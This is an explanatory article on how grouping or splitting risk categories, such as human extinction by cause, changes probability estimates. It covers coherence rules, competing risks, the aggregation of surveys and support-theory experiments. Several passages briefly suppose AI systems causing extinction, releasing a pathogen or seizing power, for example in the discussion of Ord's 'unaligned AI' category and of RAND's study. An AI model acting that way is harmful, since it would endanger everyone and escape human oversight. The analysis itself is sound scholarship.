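# How grouping and splitting risk categories affects probability estimates

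## What does it mean to divide a risk into categories?

A risk category is a group of possible outcomes under one name. "Human extinction" is one such category, and "human extinction caused by artificial intelligence (AI)" is a narrower one. Anyone who estimates a risk has to choose how finely to divide the possibilities, and that choice can affect the estimate. People often give quite different totals for the same danger depending on whether it is described in a single phrase or cause by cause. Psychologists study how this happens, while philosophers and statisticians ask what the figures ought to be. Human extinction is a useful test case because nobody can check an estimate of it against a track record, so the form of the question can affect the answer a lot.

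### Probabilities, outcomes and partitions

A probability is a number between 0 (impossible) and 1 (certain). It is commonly read either as how often something happens over many trials (a frequency) or as how strongly a person believes it will happen (a degree of belief). Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, observe that degrees of belief dominate research on threats to humanity's survival. Researchers have little choice because, as ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) points out in *Extinction of the human species*, humans are so unlike other species that there are no similar extinctions to learn from. Here, "probability" means degree of belief unless a frequency is clearly meant.

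One old way to define a degree of belief is through betting. If you think 5 cents is the fair price, whether you are buying or selling, for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains tomorrow, then your probability of rain is 5 percent. Bets on extinction are awkward because nobody would be left to collect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) mentions a man in Britain who placed such a bet during the solar eclipse of August 1999, which would have paid a million pounds if the world had ended. The usual solution is to ask only what price the person considers fair, whether or not any money changes hands.

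Three more terms come from mathematics. An *outcome* is one way things could turn out, described in as much detail as the question needs. An *event* is any set of outcomes. For example, when someone rolls a die, "even" is the event made up of the outcomes 2, 4 and 6. A *partition* is a list of outcomes of which exactly one must happen, so no two can happen together and the list leaves nothing out.

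The simplest partition of the question "Will humans die out before the end of this century?" has two outcomes, yes and no. A more detailed partition splits "yes" by cause. The table shows both lists, with percentages invented for illustration.

| Two-outcome list | Six-outcome list |
|---|---|
| Extinction: 4% | Extinction caused by AI: 2% |
| | Extinction caused by an engineered pandemic: 1% |
| | Extinction caused by nuclear war: 0.5% |
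| | Extinction from natural causes: 0.1% |
| | Extinction from anything else: 0.4% |
| Survival: 96% | Survival: 96% |

Moving from the left column to the right *refines* the partition, and moving back *coarsens* it. Neither move changes the world or the evidence. Extinction caused by AI and extinction from any cause are *nested categories*, because the second includes all of the first. Extinction caused by AI and extinction caused by nuclear war are separate entries on the list, and neither contains the other.

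The "anything else" line is the *residual category*. Without it, the five-way split of "yes" would leave out any danger the list doesn't name. What it covers depends on the other lines. If a line for runaway climate change is added, "anything else" covers less, even though its wording stays the same. So two estimates for "anything else" are comparable only if they come from lists that name the same causes.

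### The two rules

Nearly everything that follows rests on two rules. One is that a part is never more probable than the whole that contains it. In symbols, where P(A) stands for the probability of event A:

If A ⊆ B (every outcome in A is also in B), then P(A) ≤ P(B).

In the example, the probability a person gives to extinction from any cause must be at least as high as the probability they give to extinction caused by AI.

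The other rule is *additivity*: parts that do not overlap add up to the whole.

If events A and B cannot both happen (A ∩ B = ∅), then the probability that A or B happens is P(A ∪ B) = P(A) + P(B).

The same holds for any finite number of parts, provided that no two of them overlap. Writing E for extinction, with a subscript for each cause:

P(E) = P(E_AI) + P(E_pandemic) + P(E_nuclear) + P(E_natural) + P(E_else)

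With the invented figures, the total is 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 4 percent. Additivity is one of the three axioms of probability that the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov set down in 1933. The others are that no probability is negative and that the set of all outcomes has probability 1. The part-whole rule follows from these axioms. If A is part of B, then B consists of A and the rest of B, which do not overlap, so P(B) equals P(A) plus the probability of the rest. That probability cannot be negative, so P(B) cannot be smaller than P(A). A set of estimates that follows these rules is *coherent*. The classic argument for coherence is that a shrewd bettor can win money from anyone whose estimates lack it, whatever happens.

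The part-whole rule only lets us compare a category with the categories inside it. Otherwise, a category that covers more kinds of events isn't necessarily more probable. "Natural causes" includes asteroids, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and more, while "nuclear war" is a single item, but the rule doesn't imply that natural causes are more likely. ÓhÉigeartaigh judges extinction from threats unrelated to human activity to be extremely unlikely, however many such threats there are.

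Additivity has a condition too, which is that the parts must not overlap. When they do, the general formula subtracts the shared portion so as not to count it twice:

P(A ∪ B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A ∩ B)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the chance that a die shows an odd number or a number less than 4. Each has probability 3/6, but adding them counts 1 and 3 twice, so the answer is 3/6 + 3/6 − 2/6 = 4/6, not 1. The same correction can matter for extinction. Suppose a forecaster gives a 2 percent chance of extinction from AI and a 1 percent chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic, and both figures include the same 0.5 percent chance that an AI system causes extinction by releasing a manufactured virus. The probability of extinction from AI or an engineered pandemic is then 2.5 percent, not 3.

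### Real lists of risks are rarely partitions

Most published lists contain overlap of this kind. For *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) asked participants at a conference in Oxford in July 2008 for their best guesses about eight dangers before 2100. The form had one line for deaths in "all wars" and another for deaths in "all nuclear wars", which the first already includes. Weapons built with molecular nanotechnology had their own line, though an army might well use them in a war. The form had no residual category, but Sandberg and Bostrom did not intend the list to be complete and invited respondents to add to it. The additions included asteroid impacts, climate disasters, a totalitarian world government and, from some people, simply "other risks". Because the list has overlaps and omissions, nobody can expect the estimates for the separate dangers to add up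 to the overall probability of extinction.

Some of the overlap between categories comes from careless drafting, but much of it comes from the nature of the risks. Beard and colleagues note that most studies treat threats as distinct, whereas a global catastrophe tends to need several things at once: an event that starts it, a breakdown that spreads it around the world, and a failure to contain it. A label such as "nuclear war" names only the first of these. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks nuclear war is unlikely to kill everyone directly, but imagines one that leaves the world too damaged to mount a mission to deflect an asteroid. The resulting extinction could be counted under war or under natural causes. Similarly, a war in which one side releases a pathogen could be counted under war or under disease.

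AI risk is especially hard to separate from other risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which draws on workshops about biological, cyber, nuclear and military risks, concludes that AI risk "does not sit within any single domain or threat actor". In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, describes how he and two colleagues examined whether an AI system could exterminate humanity by exploiting nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change. Extinction caused by an AI using pathogens, which they considered plausible though very hard to carry out, would belong under both "AI" and "engineered pandemic" in the table above.

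There are two ways to restore a partition. The first is to give every combination of causes its own line. Four named causes require sixteen lines, since each cause is either involved or not (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16), and the line with none of them involved is the residual category. This method is exact, but hardly anyone could fill in all sixteen lines sensibly. The second is to use a tie-breaking convention, such as assigning each extinction to whatever began the chain of events. The running example uses that convention, so a nuclear war that leads to the release of a pathogen counts as nuclear war, and a pandemic that an AI system starts on its own initiative counts as AI. A pandemic caused by a terrorist who asked a chatbot for help with a virus counts as engineered pandemic. Someone else could reasonably count that last case as AI, and would then give AI a higher probability without disagreeing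 about what might happen.

Even the category of "natural" risks depends on a convention about what to include. ÓhÉigeartaigh classes naturally arising pandemics among the threats linked to human activity, because their spread depends heavily on people's contact with each other and with their environment. In the running example, they count as natural because no one made the pathogen.

Other lists mix causes with results. The best-known set of existential risk estimates is in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), whose categories MichaelA examines in a forum post, *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020). Ord has two catch-all categories for risks of human origin, "unforeseen" and "other", and the second includes nanotechnology, aliens and "dystopian scenarios". Nanotechnology is a cause, whereas a dystopia is a result that many causes, including AI,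 could produce. MichaelA is also unsure how much Ord's category of "unaligned artificial intelligence" covers. It might include only systems that pursue their own goals and seize power, or it might also include obedient systems that make disastrous mistakes, systems that serve a malicious owner, and systems that upset the nuclear balance as a side effect. A reader who interprets the category narrowly when Ord meant it broadly will overestimate the narrow danger.

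### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

The whole can be as slippery as the parts. Writers on these subjects use three terms that sound alike and cover different ground.

*Extinction*, the narrowest category in ordinary use, means that the human species dies out. This condition is hard to meet. Vermeer points out that a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

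Ord defines an *existential catastrophe* as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction is one example. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives others: a nuclear war after which a small population lives at subsistence level and never rebuilds an advanced civilisation, or an oppressive regime that takes permanent control of the world. She also explains why not every extinction qualifies. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so the extinction has to be *premature*. Human extinction would also not be an existential catastrophe if humans gave way to successors who were just as intelligent and just as capable of well-being.

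*Global catastrophe* is a looser term. The essay *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* (2020) takes its definition from Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who count a disaster with 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage and exclude one with 10,000 deaths or 10 billion dollars of damage. They deliberately leave the cutoff between these levels vague. Others set different thresholds, such as the Global Challenges Foundation, which uses the death of a tenth of the world's population.

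Extinction is a kind of global catastrophe, so it cannot be the more probable of the two. Existential catastrophe, however, is not entirely contained within global catastrophe. The *Venn diagrams* essay describes a "desired dystopia", in which people contentedly lock in a deeply flawed way of life. Humanity's potential would be lost without a surge of deaths or an economic collapse, so this would not be a global catastrophe on Bostrom and Ćirković's definition. A person's estimate for existential catastrophe therefore doesn't have to be lower than their estimate for global catastrophe, although in practice it nearly always should be, because disasters that kill millions without destroying humanity's potential are much more likely.

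Writers often switch between "extinction" and "existential risk", sometimes deliberately. ÓhÉigeartaigh defines both terms, then uses them interchangeably because his subject is extinction. That works within a single review, but someone who compares an extinction estimate from one source with an existential catastrophe estimate from another can mistake a difference in definitions for a disagreement. In the running example, "extinction" always has its narrow meaning.

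### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Suppose a woman tells an interviewer that the chance of human extinction this century is 2 percent. A week later, having learned nothing new, she estimates the chance of extinction from each of the five causes in the table, and her answers add up to 6 percent. Why do the two totals differ?

A psychologist would want to know why the figure rose. The list may have reminded her of dangers she had forgotten, or she may have felt that she should give every line some probability. Only experiments can show how dividing a risk changes the estimates people give.

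She gave 2 percent for extinction as a whole and 6 percent for the five causes combined. Whatever her reasons, these estimates are inconsistent, because the causes cover every way extinction could happen and do not overlap. Consistency alone does not determine which estimate she should change. She could raise the whole to 6 percent, cut each part to a third of its current value, or settle somewhere in between. Any of these would satisfy the axioms of probability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as "silent regarding the initial assignment of probabilities".

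Coherence doesn't settle how much probability each category deserves given the evidence. Someone who put extinction this century at 99 percent and divided that figure among the causes would be coherent and, almost certainly, badly wrong. The number of outcomes listed doesn't help much either. Giving each outcome an equal share would make extinction 50 percent likely on the two-outcome list and five in six on the six-outcome list, and both answers are absurd. Nor does the arithmetic show whether the woman's lower figure was sounder than her later 6 percent. The list may have reminded her of real dangers she had overlooked, in which case 6 percent is closer to what her own knowledge supports. Or it may have led her to add a small, unjustified amount on every line.

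## What must hold between the estimate for a category and the estimates for its parts?

The woman's estimates of 2 percent for extinction and 6 percent for its five causes were inconsistent because the causes did not overlap. When causes overlap, their probabilities can add up to more than the probability of the whole category without being inconsistent. How much more depends on how often the causes would occur together.

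### How high and how low the total can be

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of an extinction in which AI plays a part, 5 percent for one in which an engineered pandemic plays a part, and 3 percent for one in which nuclear war does. (These figures are again invented, and larger than the earlier ones so that the effects are easier to see.) Even if she says nothing about overlap, the probability of extinction from at least one of the three must lie between 10 and 18 percent. For any events A₁ to Aₙ:

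largest P(Aᵢ) ≤ P(A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₙ)

The lower limit follows from the part-whole rule. The total falls to 10 percent if every extinction that involved a pandemic or a nuclear war would also involve AI. The upper limit, given by Boole's inequality, is the sum of the parts, capped at 100 percent. The total equals that sum when no two causes occur together. Narrowing the range requires some information about the overlap.

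One common assumption is that the causes are *independent*, meaning that news about one would not change the probability of the others. The chance of escaping all of them is then the product of the chances of escaping each:

P(at least one) = 1 − (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.97) = 1 − 0.829 = 0.171

The total is 17.1 percent rather than 18 because simple addition counts the cases with two causes twice, and those cases come to about 0.9 of a percentage point.

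The causes are often not clearly independent. A severe crisis between great powers would make both nuclear war and the release of a pathogen more likely, and such a link generally lowers the total towards the probability of the largest part. But when the probabilities are small, the total for independent causes is close to their sum. Five independent causes at 1.2 percent each give a total of 5.9 percent, against a sum of 6 percent, so independence could not explain a gap like the woman's.

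### Extinction can happen only once

It is also odd to assume that extinctions from different causes are independent, since a war can't cause extinction if a pandemic has already killed everyone. Independence might instead hold between the risks that each cause would pose if it were the only one. Statisticians who study causes of death have names for these two kinds of probability. The tutorial *Competing risks* defines the *net* probability of dying of cancer as the probability in a hypothetical world without other causes of death, and the *crude* probability as the probability when other causes are present.

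Read the 10, 5 and 3 percent as net probabilities for the century. To find the crude ones we need the *hazard* of each cause, which is the rate at which it strikes at a given moment if nothing has struck yet. As *Comparative Review of Modern Competing Risk Methods in High-dimensional Settings* (2025) sets out, the hazards of the separate causes add up exactly to the overall hazard. Call the hazard of cause i hᵢ and the total H, both per century, and suppose that they stay constant. Humanity is still there at time t with probability e^(−Ht), and the chance that cause i then strikes in the next short interval dt is hᵢ dt. Multiplying the two and summing over the whole century gives

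P(cause i ends humanity) = (hᵢ / H) × (1 − e^(−H))

The first factor is cause i's share of the probability of extinction from any of the causes, and the second is that probability. *Estimation of ascertainment bias and its effect on power in clinical trials* (Greene et al., 2020) derives the same formula for trials in which some patients die before the event under study. A net probability p corresponds to a hazard of −ln(1 − p), so the three hazards are about 0.105, 0.051 and 0.030.

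| Cause | Probability if it were the only danger | Probability with all three present | Fall in the total if it were removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 9.6% | 9.2 points |
| Engineered pandemic | 5% | 4.7% | 4.4 points |
| Nuclear war | 3% | 2.8% | 2.6 points |
| All three together | 17.1% | 17.1% | 17.1 points |

Only the middle column adds up to the total risk. The net probabilities sum to 18 percent, which is too high because they leave out the chance that another catastrophe happens first. The falls in the last column sum to about 16 points, which is too low because removing one risk leaves the other two. Removing AI, for example, lowers the total by 9.2 points, less than its 9.6-point share in the middle column.

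When risks are large, a risk's share of the total can be much bigger than the amount the total would fall if that risk were removed. If each of two independent dangers would have a 50 percent chance of ending humanity by itself, together they have a 75 percent chance, and an equal split assigns 37.5 points to each. Removing one lowers the total by only 25 points, to 50 percent. The difference is tiny when risks are small. In the earlier table, AI accounted for 2 of the 4 points, and removing it would lower the total by 1.98 points. In a forum discussion of his work on the subject, the philosopher Adam Elga agrees that the interaction between risks makes very little difference when all of them are close to zero.

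The crude probability of one cause also depends on the hazards from the others. Doubling the hazard from AI would cut the pandemic probability from 4.7 to 4.4 percent, although pathogens would be as dangerous as before. So a forecaster who has become more worried about AI may have good reason to lower her other estimates slightly.

Cancer caused nearly 18 percent of deaths in the United States when Keyfitz (1977), in *What Difference Would It Make if Cancer Were Eradicated*, calculated how much a complete cure would extend life. Using 1964 death rates for American men, he found that it would add about 2.3 years, or 3 percent, to life expectancy, because many of the people saved would soon die of heart disease or something else. This figure was an upper limit because it assumed that people saved from cancer would face the same risk from other causes as everyone else, when they are probably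 frailer than average.

Keyfitz also worried about the categories themselves. If cancer and heart disease are just two effects of ageing, eradicating either may do little good. The same could be true of nuclear war and engineered pandemics if both would mostly result from rivalry between states.

*Understanding competing risks* notes that data generally cannot show how far competing causes of death depend on each other, because nobody observes when a second cause would have killed someone who has already died from the first. This is a problem even with millions of death certificates, and extinction has no such records. Estimating the net probability of extinction from one cause therefore requires imagining a world without the other dangers. It is safer to read a survey question as asking for the crude probability, which is the chance that a cause leads to extinction with the other dangers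 present. Only crude probabilities have to add up to the probability for the whole category.

### The argument from betting

The oldest argument that estimates should obey these rules uses bets. Suppose a traveller thinks there is a 10 percent chance that weather will cancel his flight and a 5 percent chance that anything at all will cancel it. He should then be willing to pay 10 dollars for a bet that pays 100 dollars if weather cancels the flight, and to sell for 5 dollars a bet that pays 100 dollars if anything cancels it. Someone who takes the other side of both bets will win at least 5 dollars from him whatever happens.

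| What happens | Weather ticket (bought for 10) | Any-cause ticket (sold for 5) | Traveller's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather cancels the flight | +90 | −95 | −5 |
| Something else cancels it | −10 | −95 | −105 |
| The flight leaves | −10 | +5 | −5 |

He loses at least 5 dollars in every case, and the bettor doesn't need to know anything about the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to a passing remark by the British philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti developed it independently a few years later. Whenever someone's prices break the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees them a loss. If the prices obey the axioms, no set of bets does, with some restrictions on which bets are allowed.

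The woman's estimates would also lead her to accept bets that lose money whatever happens, at least on paper. If each winning ticket is worth 100 dollars, she would pay a total of 6 dollars for five tickets, one on each cause of extinction, and sell a ticket on extinction from any cause for 2 dollars. If humanity survives, she loses 4 dollars. If it dies out, the 100 dollars she wins on one ticket cancels the 100 she owes on the ticket she sold, and she still loses 4.

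But nobody would be left to settle a bet on extinction. A self-interested person would therefore pay nothing for a ticket that pays out if extinction happens, and would sell one at any price, however likely she thought extinction was, so we couldn't infer her beliefs from her prices.

Even with ordinary bets, the threat of losing money is a weak reason to be coherent. The traveller can refuse to bet, or he may meet a careless bettor who takes the wrong side and gives him a sure gain. Bets that are each fairly priced may also be unacceptable together. In the encyclopedia's example, someone who has 4 dollars and needs 2 for the bus might buy either of two 2-dollar tickets but not both.

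Many philosophers therefore treat the lost money as exposing an inconsistency that was already there. Ramsey wrote that an incoherent person's choice "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him". The traveller's weather ticket can never pay unless the other ticket pays too, so it makes no sense to value it more highly. This version of the argument applies better to extinction, because someone only has to compare two tickets, not cash them. It still assumes that beliefs should correspond to the values people put on bets, and according to the encyclopedia there is little reason to think that all beliefs must.

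### The argument from accuracy

The other main argument is based on accuracy instead of bets. It assumes that estimates should be close to the truth, which counts as 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. The distance is often measured by the squared error, so an estimate of 0.1 for an event that happens has an error of (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The traveller gave 10 percent to weather and 5 percent to any cause, but could have given 7.5 percent to both. The table shows the sum of the two squared errors for each pair of estimates.

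| What happens | Error of 10% (weather) and 5% (any cause) | Error of 7.5% for both |
|---|---|---|
| Weather cancels the flight | 0.9² + 0.95² = 1.7125 | 0.925² + 0.925² = 1.71125 |
| Something else cancels it | 0.1² + 0.95² = 0.9125 | 0.075² + 0.925² = 0.86125 |
| The flight leaves | 0.1² + 0.05² = 0.0125 | 0.075² + 0.075² = 0.01125 |

The second pair is closer to the truth in all three cases. The margin is tiny in two of them, but the traveller could have known before looking at any forecast that his own pair would do worse. A graph helps to explain why. With the estimate for weather on one axis and the estimate for any cause on the other, the coherent pairs fill a triangle whose corners are the three possible truths. The traveller's pair lies just outside the triangle, and moving it to the nearest point of the triangle, 7.5 percent for both, brings it closer to all three corners.

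De Finetti proved that for every incoherent set of estimates, some coherent set has a lower squared error whatever happens. He and the American statistician Leonard Savage presented the result as a game in which a player is fined for inaccuracy and tries to lose as little money as possible. In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, Joyce (1998) objected that this still made coherence a matter of saving money. He argued that beliefs aim at accuracy even when there is no fine, and he extended the proof from squared error to every measure of accuracy that meets a set of conditions he defends. His version suits extinction well, since an estimate can be inaccurate even if nobody survives to score it.

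The most telling objection is that improving accuracy can conflict with following the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) credits it to Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson, who use a trick coin, but the same problem arises with the flight. Suppose the traveller's 10 percent for weather comes from years of good records, and his 5 percent for any cause is a hasty guess. Lowering the first figure to 7.5 would disregard good evidence, so the sensible repair is to keep it and raise the other to at least 10. Yet no pair that keeps the 10 is more accurate than his original pair in every case. With 10 percent for both, the error when the flight leaves is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, which is worse than the original pair's 0.0125. Easwaran and Fitelson conclude that a person may have grounds to stay incoherent when every pair that is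 sure to be more accurate conflicts with the evidence.

That seems too generous to the traveller. If his records show that weather alone cancels one flight in ten, then at least one flight in ten is cancelled overall, so his evidence never supported 5 percent for the whole. The objection does show that the sure improvement need not be the right repair. Aaron Bronfman similarly objects that different measures of accuracy can favour different rival estimates, so there may be no single set that the incoherent person ought to adopt.

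Squared errors add up across categories, so a forecaster could lower her total simply by giving no estimate for some of the causes. The argument therefore applies only when comparing estimates for the same categories, and it cannot be used to show that a coarse list is better than a fine one.

### What coherence leaves open

Neither argument establishes the right probability of anything, and coherence sets quite loose limits. Someone who gives 2 percent to extinction caused by AI can coherently give anything from 2 to 100 percent to extinction from any cause. If she starts with 4 percent for extinction from any cause, she can give AI anything from 0 to 4 percent. So a high estimate for a part is a reason to expect a high estimate for the whole, but we can infer almost nothing about the whole from a low estimate for a part.

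Coherence also only loosely constrains how estimates change with new evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives 2 percent for AI and 4 percent for the whole category, then reads something that raises her estimate for AI. If it rises to 5 percent, her estimate for the whole category must rise to at least 5 percent too. If it rises only to 3 percent, she could stay coherent by leaving the whole at 4 percent and lowering the other causes from 2 percent to 1. But that would usually be a strange response, because evidence of greater risk from AI is rarely evidence of less risk from other causes, such as asteroids.

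The part-whole rule applies more widely than the other rule. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) point out in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that it holds whether or not the events are independent. It also holds in several alternatives to standard probability theory, including some that drop additivity.

### Groups and their medians

Everything so far concerns one person's estimates. Surveys usually publish a *median*, the middle answer when all the answers stand in order, because a few extreme replies can drag an average a long way. Unfortunately, medians don't add up. Take three forecasters who treat AI and an engineered pandemic as separate causes:

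| Forecaster | AI | Pandemic | Either one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 6% | 6% |
| Second | 6% | 0% | 6% |
| Third | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| **Median** | **1%** | **1%** | **6%** |
| **Mean** | **2⅓%** | **2⅓%** | **4⅔%** |

All three forecasters' estimates are coherent, but the medians for the parts add up to 2 percent while the median for the total is 6 percent. The first two forecasters agree that the danger is fairly high but disagree about where it comes from, and the separate medians hide their agreement. The sum of the medians can also exceed the median total. If the three had answered (3, 0), (0, 3) and (3, 3), the medians for the parts would add up to 6 percent and the median total would be 3 percent. A gap between the two figures therefore doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly.

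*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes that, for events that do not overlap, averaging the experts' totals gives the same result as averaging their estimates for each part and then adding. Few other methods have this advantage. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) cites a theorem that Kevin McConway and Carl Wagner proved in the early 1980s. It covers methods that calculate the group's estimate for an event only from the individual estimates for that event, and that keep any estimate on which everyone agrees. Among these, only averaging with fixed weights for the members always produces coherent group estimates from coherent individual ones. The median meets both conditions but isn't an average of that kind, so it must sometimes turn coherent individual estimates into incoherent group estimates.

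If the same people estimate both a category and one of its parts, and they answer coherently, the median for the category cannot be lower than the median for the part. Suppose the median for extinction caused by AI is 3 percent. Then at least half of the group gave AI 3 percent or more. Each of those people must have given extinction from any cause at least as high a probability, so its median cannot be lower than 3 percent either. If such a survey does report a higher median for the part than for the whole, at least one respondent was incoherent or understood "extinction" differently in the two questions.

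The guarantee and the advantage of the mean both disappear when different people answer the two questions. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* shows that averages can become incoherent when coherent judges each skip some questions. Suppose one forecaster gives 5 percent for extinction from AI and 6 percent for extinction from any cause, while another gives 1 percent for extinction from any cause and skips the AI question. The averages are 5 percent for extinction from AI and 3.5 percent for extinction from any cause, so the part is larger than the whole. Anyone who saw only these averages would think the group had made a mistake, although neither forecaster did.

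## Why does naming the causes of an event usually raise its judged probability?

*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) reports an experiment on causes of death in the United States. One group of people put the chance that a death has a natural cause at 58 percent on average. Other people judged narrower categories, giving 22 percent to heart attacks, 18 percent to cancer and 33 percent to "other natural causes". These estimates add up to 73 percent, but they should also add up to 58 percent because the three categories cover every natural death and don't overlap.

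People show *subadditivity* when they judge a whole category less probable than the sum of its parts judged separately, as the woman did when she gave 2 percent to extinction and a total of 6 percent to its five causes. A similar effect can appear when people give only one estimate. *Unpacking* a category means replacing its description with a list of some or all of its parts, so that a question about "natural causes" becomes one about "heart disease, cancer or any other natural cause". People often give a higher estimate for the longer description, even though the event is the same.

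### Support theory

In standard probability theory, a probability belongs to an event, however anyone words it. Tversky and Koehler proposed that the probabilities people actually give belong to descriptions. Each description has some amount of *support*, written s, which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. If exactly one of A and B is true, the judged probability of A rather than B is A's share of the total support:

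P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The theory also assumes that detail adds support. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, write this as two inequalities. If A₁ and A₂ are non-overlapping parts that together make up A, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

So a short description has no more support than a list of its parts, and the list has no more support than the parts' total when people judge each part separately.

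Suppose a person's support is 5 for "natural causes" and 3 for "unnatural causes". She will put the chance of a natural death at 5/8, or 62.5 percent. If "natural causes" is then split into heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, with supports of 3, 3 and 1, and the list gets the full sum of 7, her estimate rises to 7/10, or 70 percent, although she has learned nothing about how people die. Unpacking the alternative has the opposite effect. If "natural causes" remained a single phrase with a support of 5, but "unnatural causes" became "accident, homicide or another unnatural cause" with a support of 5, her estimate would fall to 50 percent.

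A list of causes can make an event seem more likely by reminding people of possibilities they had overlooked. It also draws attention to the listed causes, which then seem more important than they would if left unmentioned. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, compare the effect to measuring a coastline, whose measured length increases as the map gets more detailed.

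### Tests on physicians

Redelmeier and colleagues tested whether medical training protects people from the effect. They gave 59 junior hospital doctors at Stanford University a description of a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half the doctors, chosen at random, estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The rest had a list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. The researchers told both groups that the patient had only one condition and that the estimates should add up to 100 percent.

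The doctors gave "none of the above" an average of 50 percent on the short list, but they gave the entries covering the same possibilities on the long list a total of 69 percent. Because the total for each list was fixed, this increase left less for the other diagnoses, and the average for gastroenteritis fell from 31 to 16 percent. The doctors surely knew about appendicitis, but many seem to have given it too little thought until they saw it listed.

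Forgetting can't explain the result of a study by Redelmeier and colleagues. They described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 physicians at Tel Aviv University and asked each physician about one of four outcomes, assigned at random.

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for between one and ten years | 55% |
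| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |
| **Total** | **164%** |

Physicians already know that a patient might live for five more years. The outcomes are stretches of time, so the excess probably reflects attention to whichever stretch the question named, not a reminder of forgotten possibilities. The physicians also knew that colleagues were judging the other outcomes. All four average estimates were higher than the frequencies in the medical literature, so in this case the separate estimates were too high and did not correct an overall estimate that had overlooked some possibilities.

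The inconsistency is unlikely to come merely from combining averages from different people who are each coherent. Random assignment should make the groups alike apart from chance, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the total ran from 134 to 194 percent. The pattern also appears within individuals. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, asked 115 students and staff at Stanford to judge which of four social sciences a student was majoring in, given one course the student had taken. Each participant judged all four subjects, at different points in a shuffled questionnaire. Only 7 of the 115 gave judgments that totaled 100 percent or less.

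Redelmeier and colleagues gave the heart attack case to 149 medical students in Toronto and asked half of them for the chance that the patient would survive his hospital stay and the other half for the chance that he would die. The average estimates were 78 and 21 percent, which add up to 99. This suggests that people don't simply overestimate whatever they are asked about, since that would have pushed the total above 100. Support theory predicts a total of 100 percent for two possibilities because both groups compare the same two supports. When there are four possibilities, people compare each one with the other three lumped together. If each has a support of 1 but any three lumped together have a support of only 2, each is judged to have a probability of 1/3, and the total is 133 percent.

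Another possible explanation is that people treat the question as a hint, assuming that nobody would ask about a very unlikely outcome. Tversky and Koehler tested this by having people take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. People had no reason to treat this digit as a hint, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100 percent.

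Unpacking can also change what people do. Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with a fever and a headache to 148 medical students. When the description named only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20 percent recommended a brain scan. When it also named four conditions that were more serious, 32 percent did, although both versions said that many diagnoses were possible.

The instruction to make the estimates add up to 100 percent strongly affects the results. Witteman, Renooij and Koele (2007), in *Medicine in words and numbers*, sent the case of the woman with abdominal pain to Dutch general practitioners, 86 of whom replied. Their questionnaire said that the patient had only one of the illnesses but didn't tell the doctors to check their totals. "Other" averaged 66 percent on the short list, and the four lines that replaced it on the long list totaled 123 percent. The estimates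 for gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy barely changed. But if we scale each list's averages to add up to 100, "other" gets 54 percent on the short list and the four lines get 68 percent on the long one, close to the 50 and 69 percent at Stanford. Making the estimates add up therefore removes the visible inconsistency, but the list still influences them.

Koehler and colleagues also found that evidence can increase the support for every possibility at once, whereas probabilities that must add up to 1 can't all rise together. In their study, totals were higher when the student had taken a course typical of social scientists, such as statistics, than when the course was French literature or physics. Brenner and Koehler describe a similar study of a murder with five suspects, in which the total probability of guilt rose when participants read more incriminating material about all five. Someone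 who reads a frightening report on each possible cause of extinction may likewise raise every estimate without checking whether the total still makes sense.

### Searching for a lost hunter

People who plan searches for missing persons divide a map into segments, estimate the probability that the person is in each one, and reserve some probability for "the rest of the world", meaning everywhere outside the search area. As teams search segments without success, the planners shift probability towards the places nobody has searched. If they initially assign too little probability to the rest of the world, they will be slow to widen the search. In *Cognition in the woods*, Hill (2012) writes that this is the most common reason for a long delay in finding someone.

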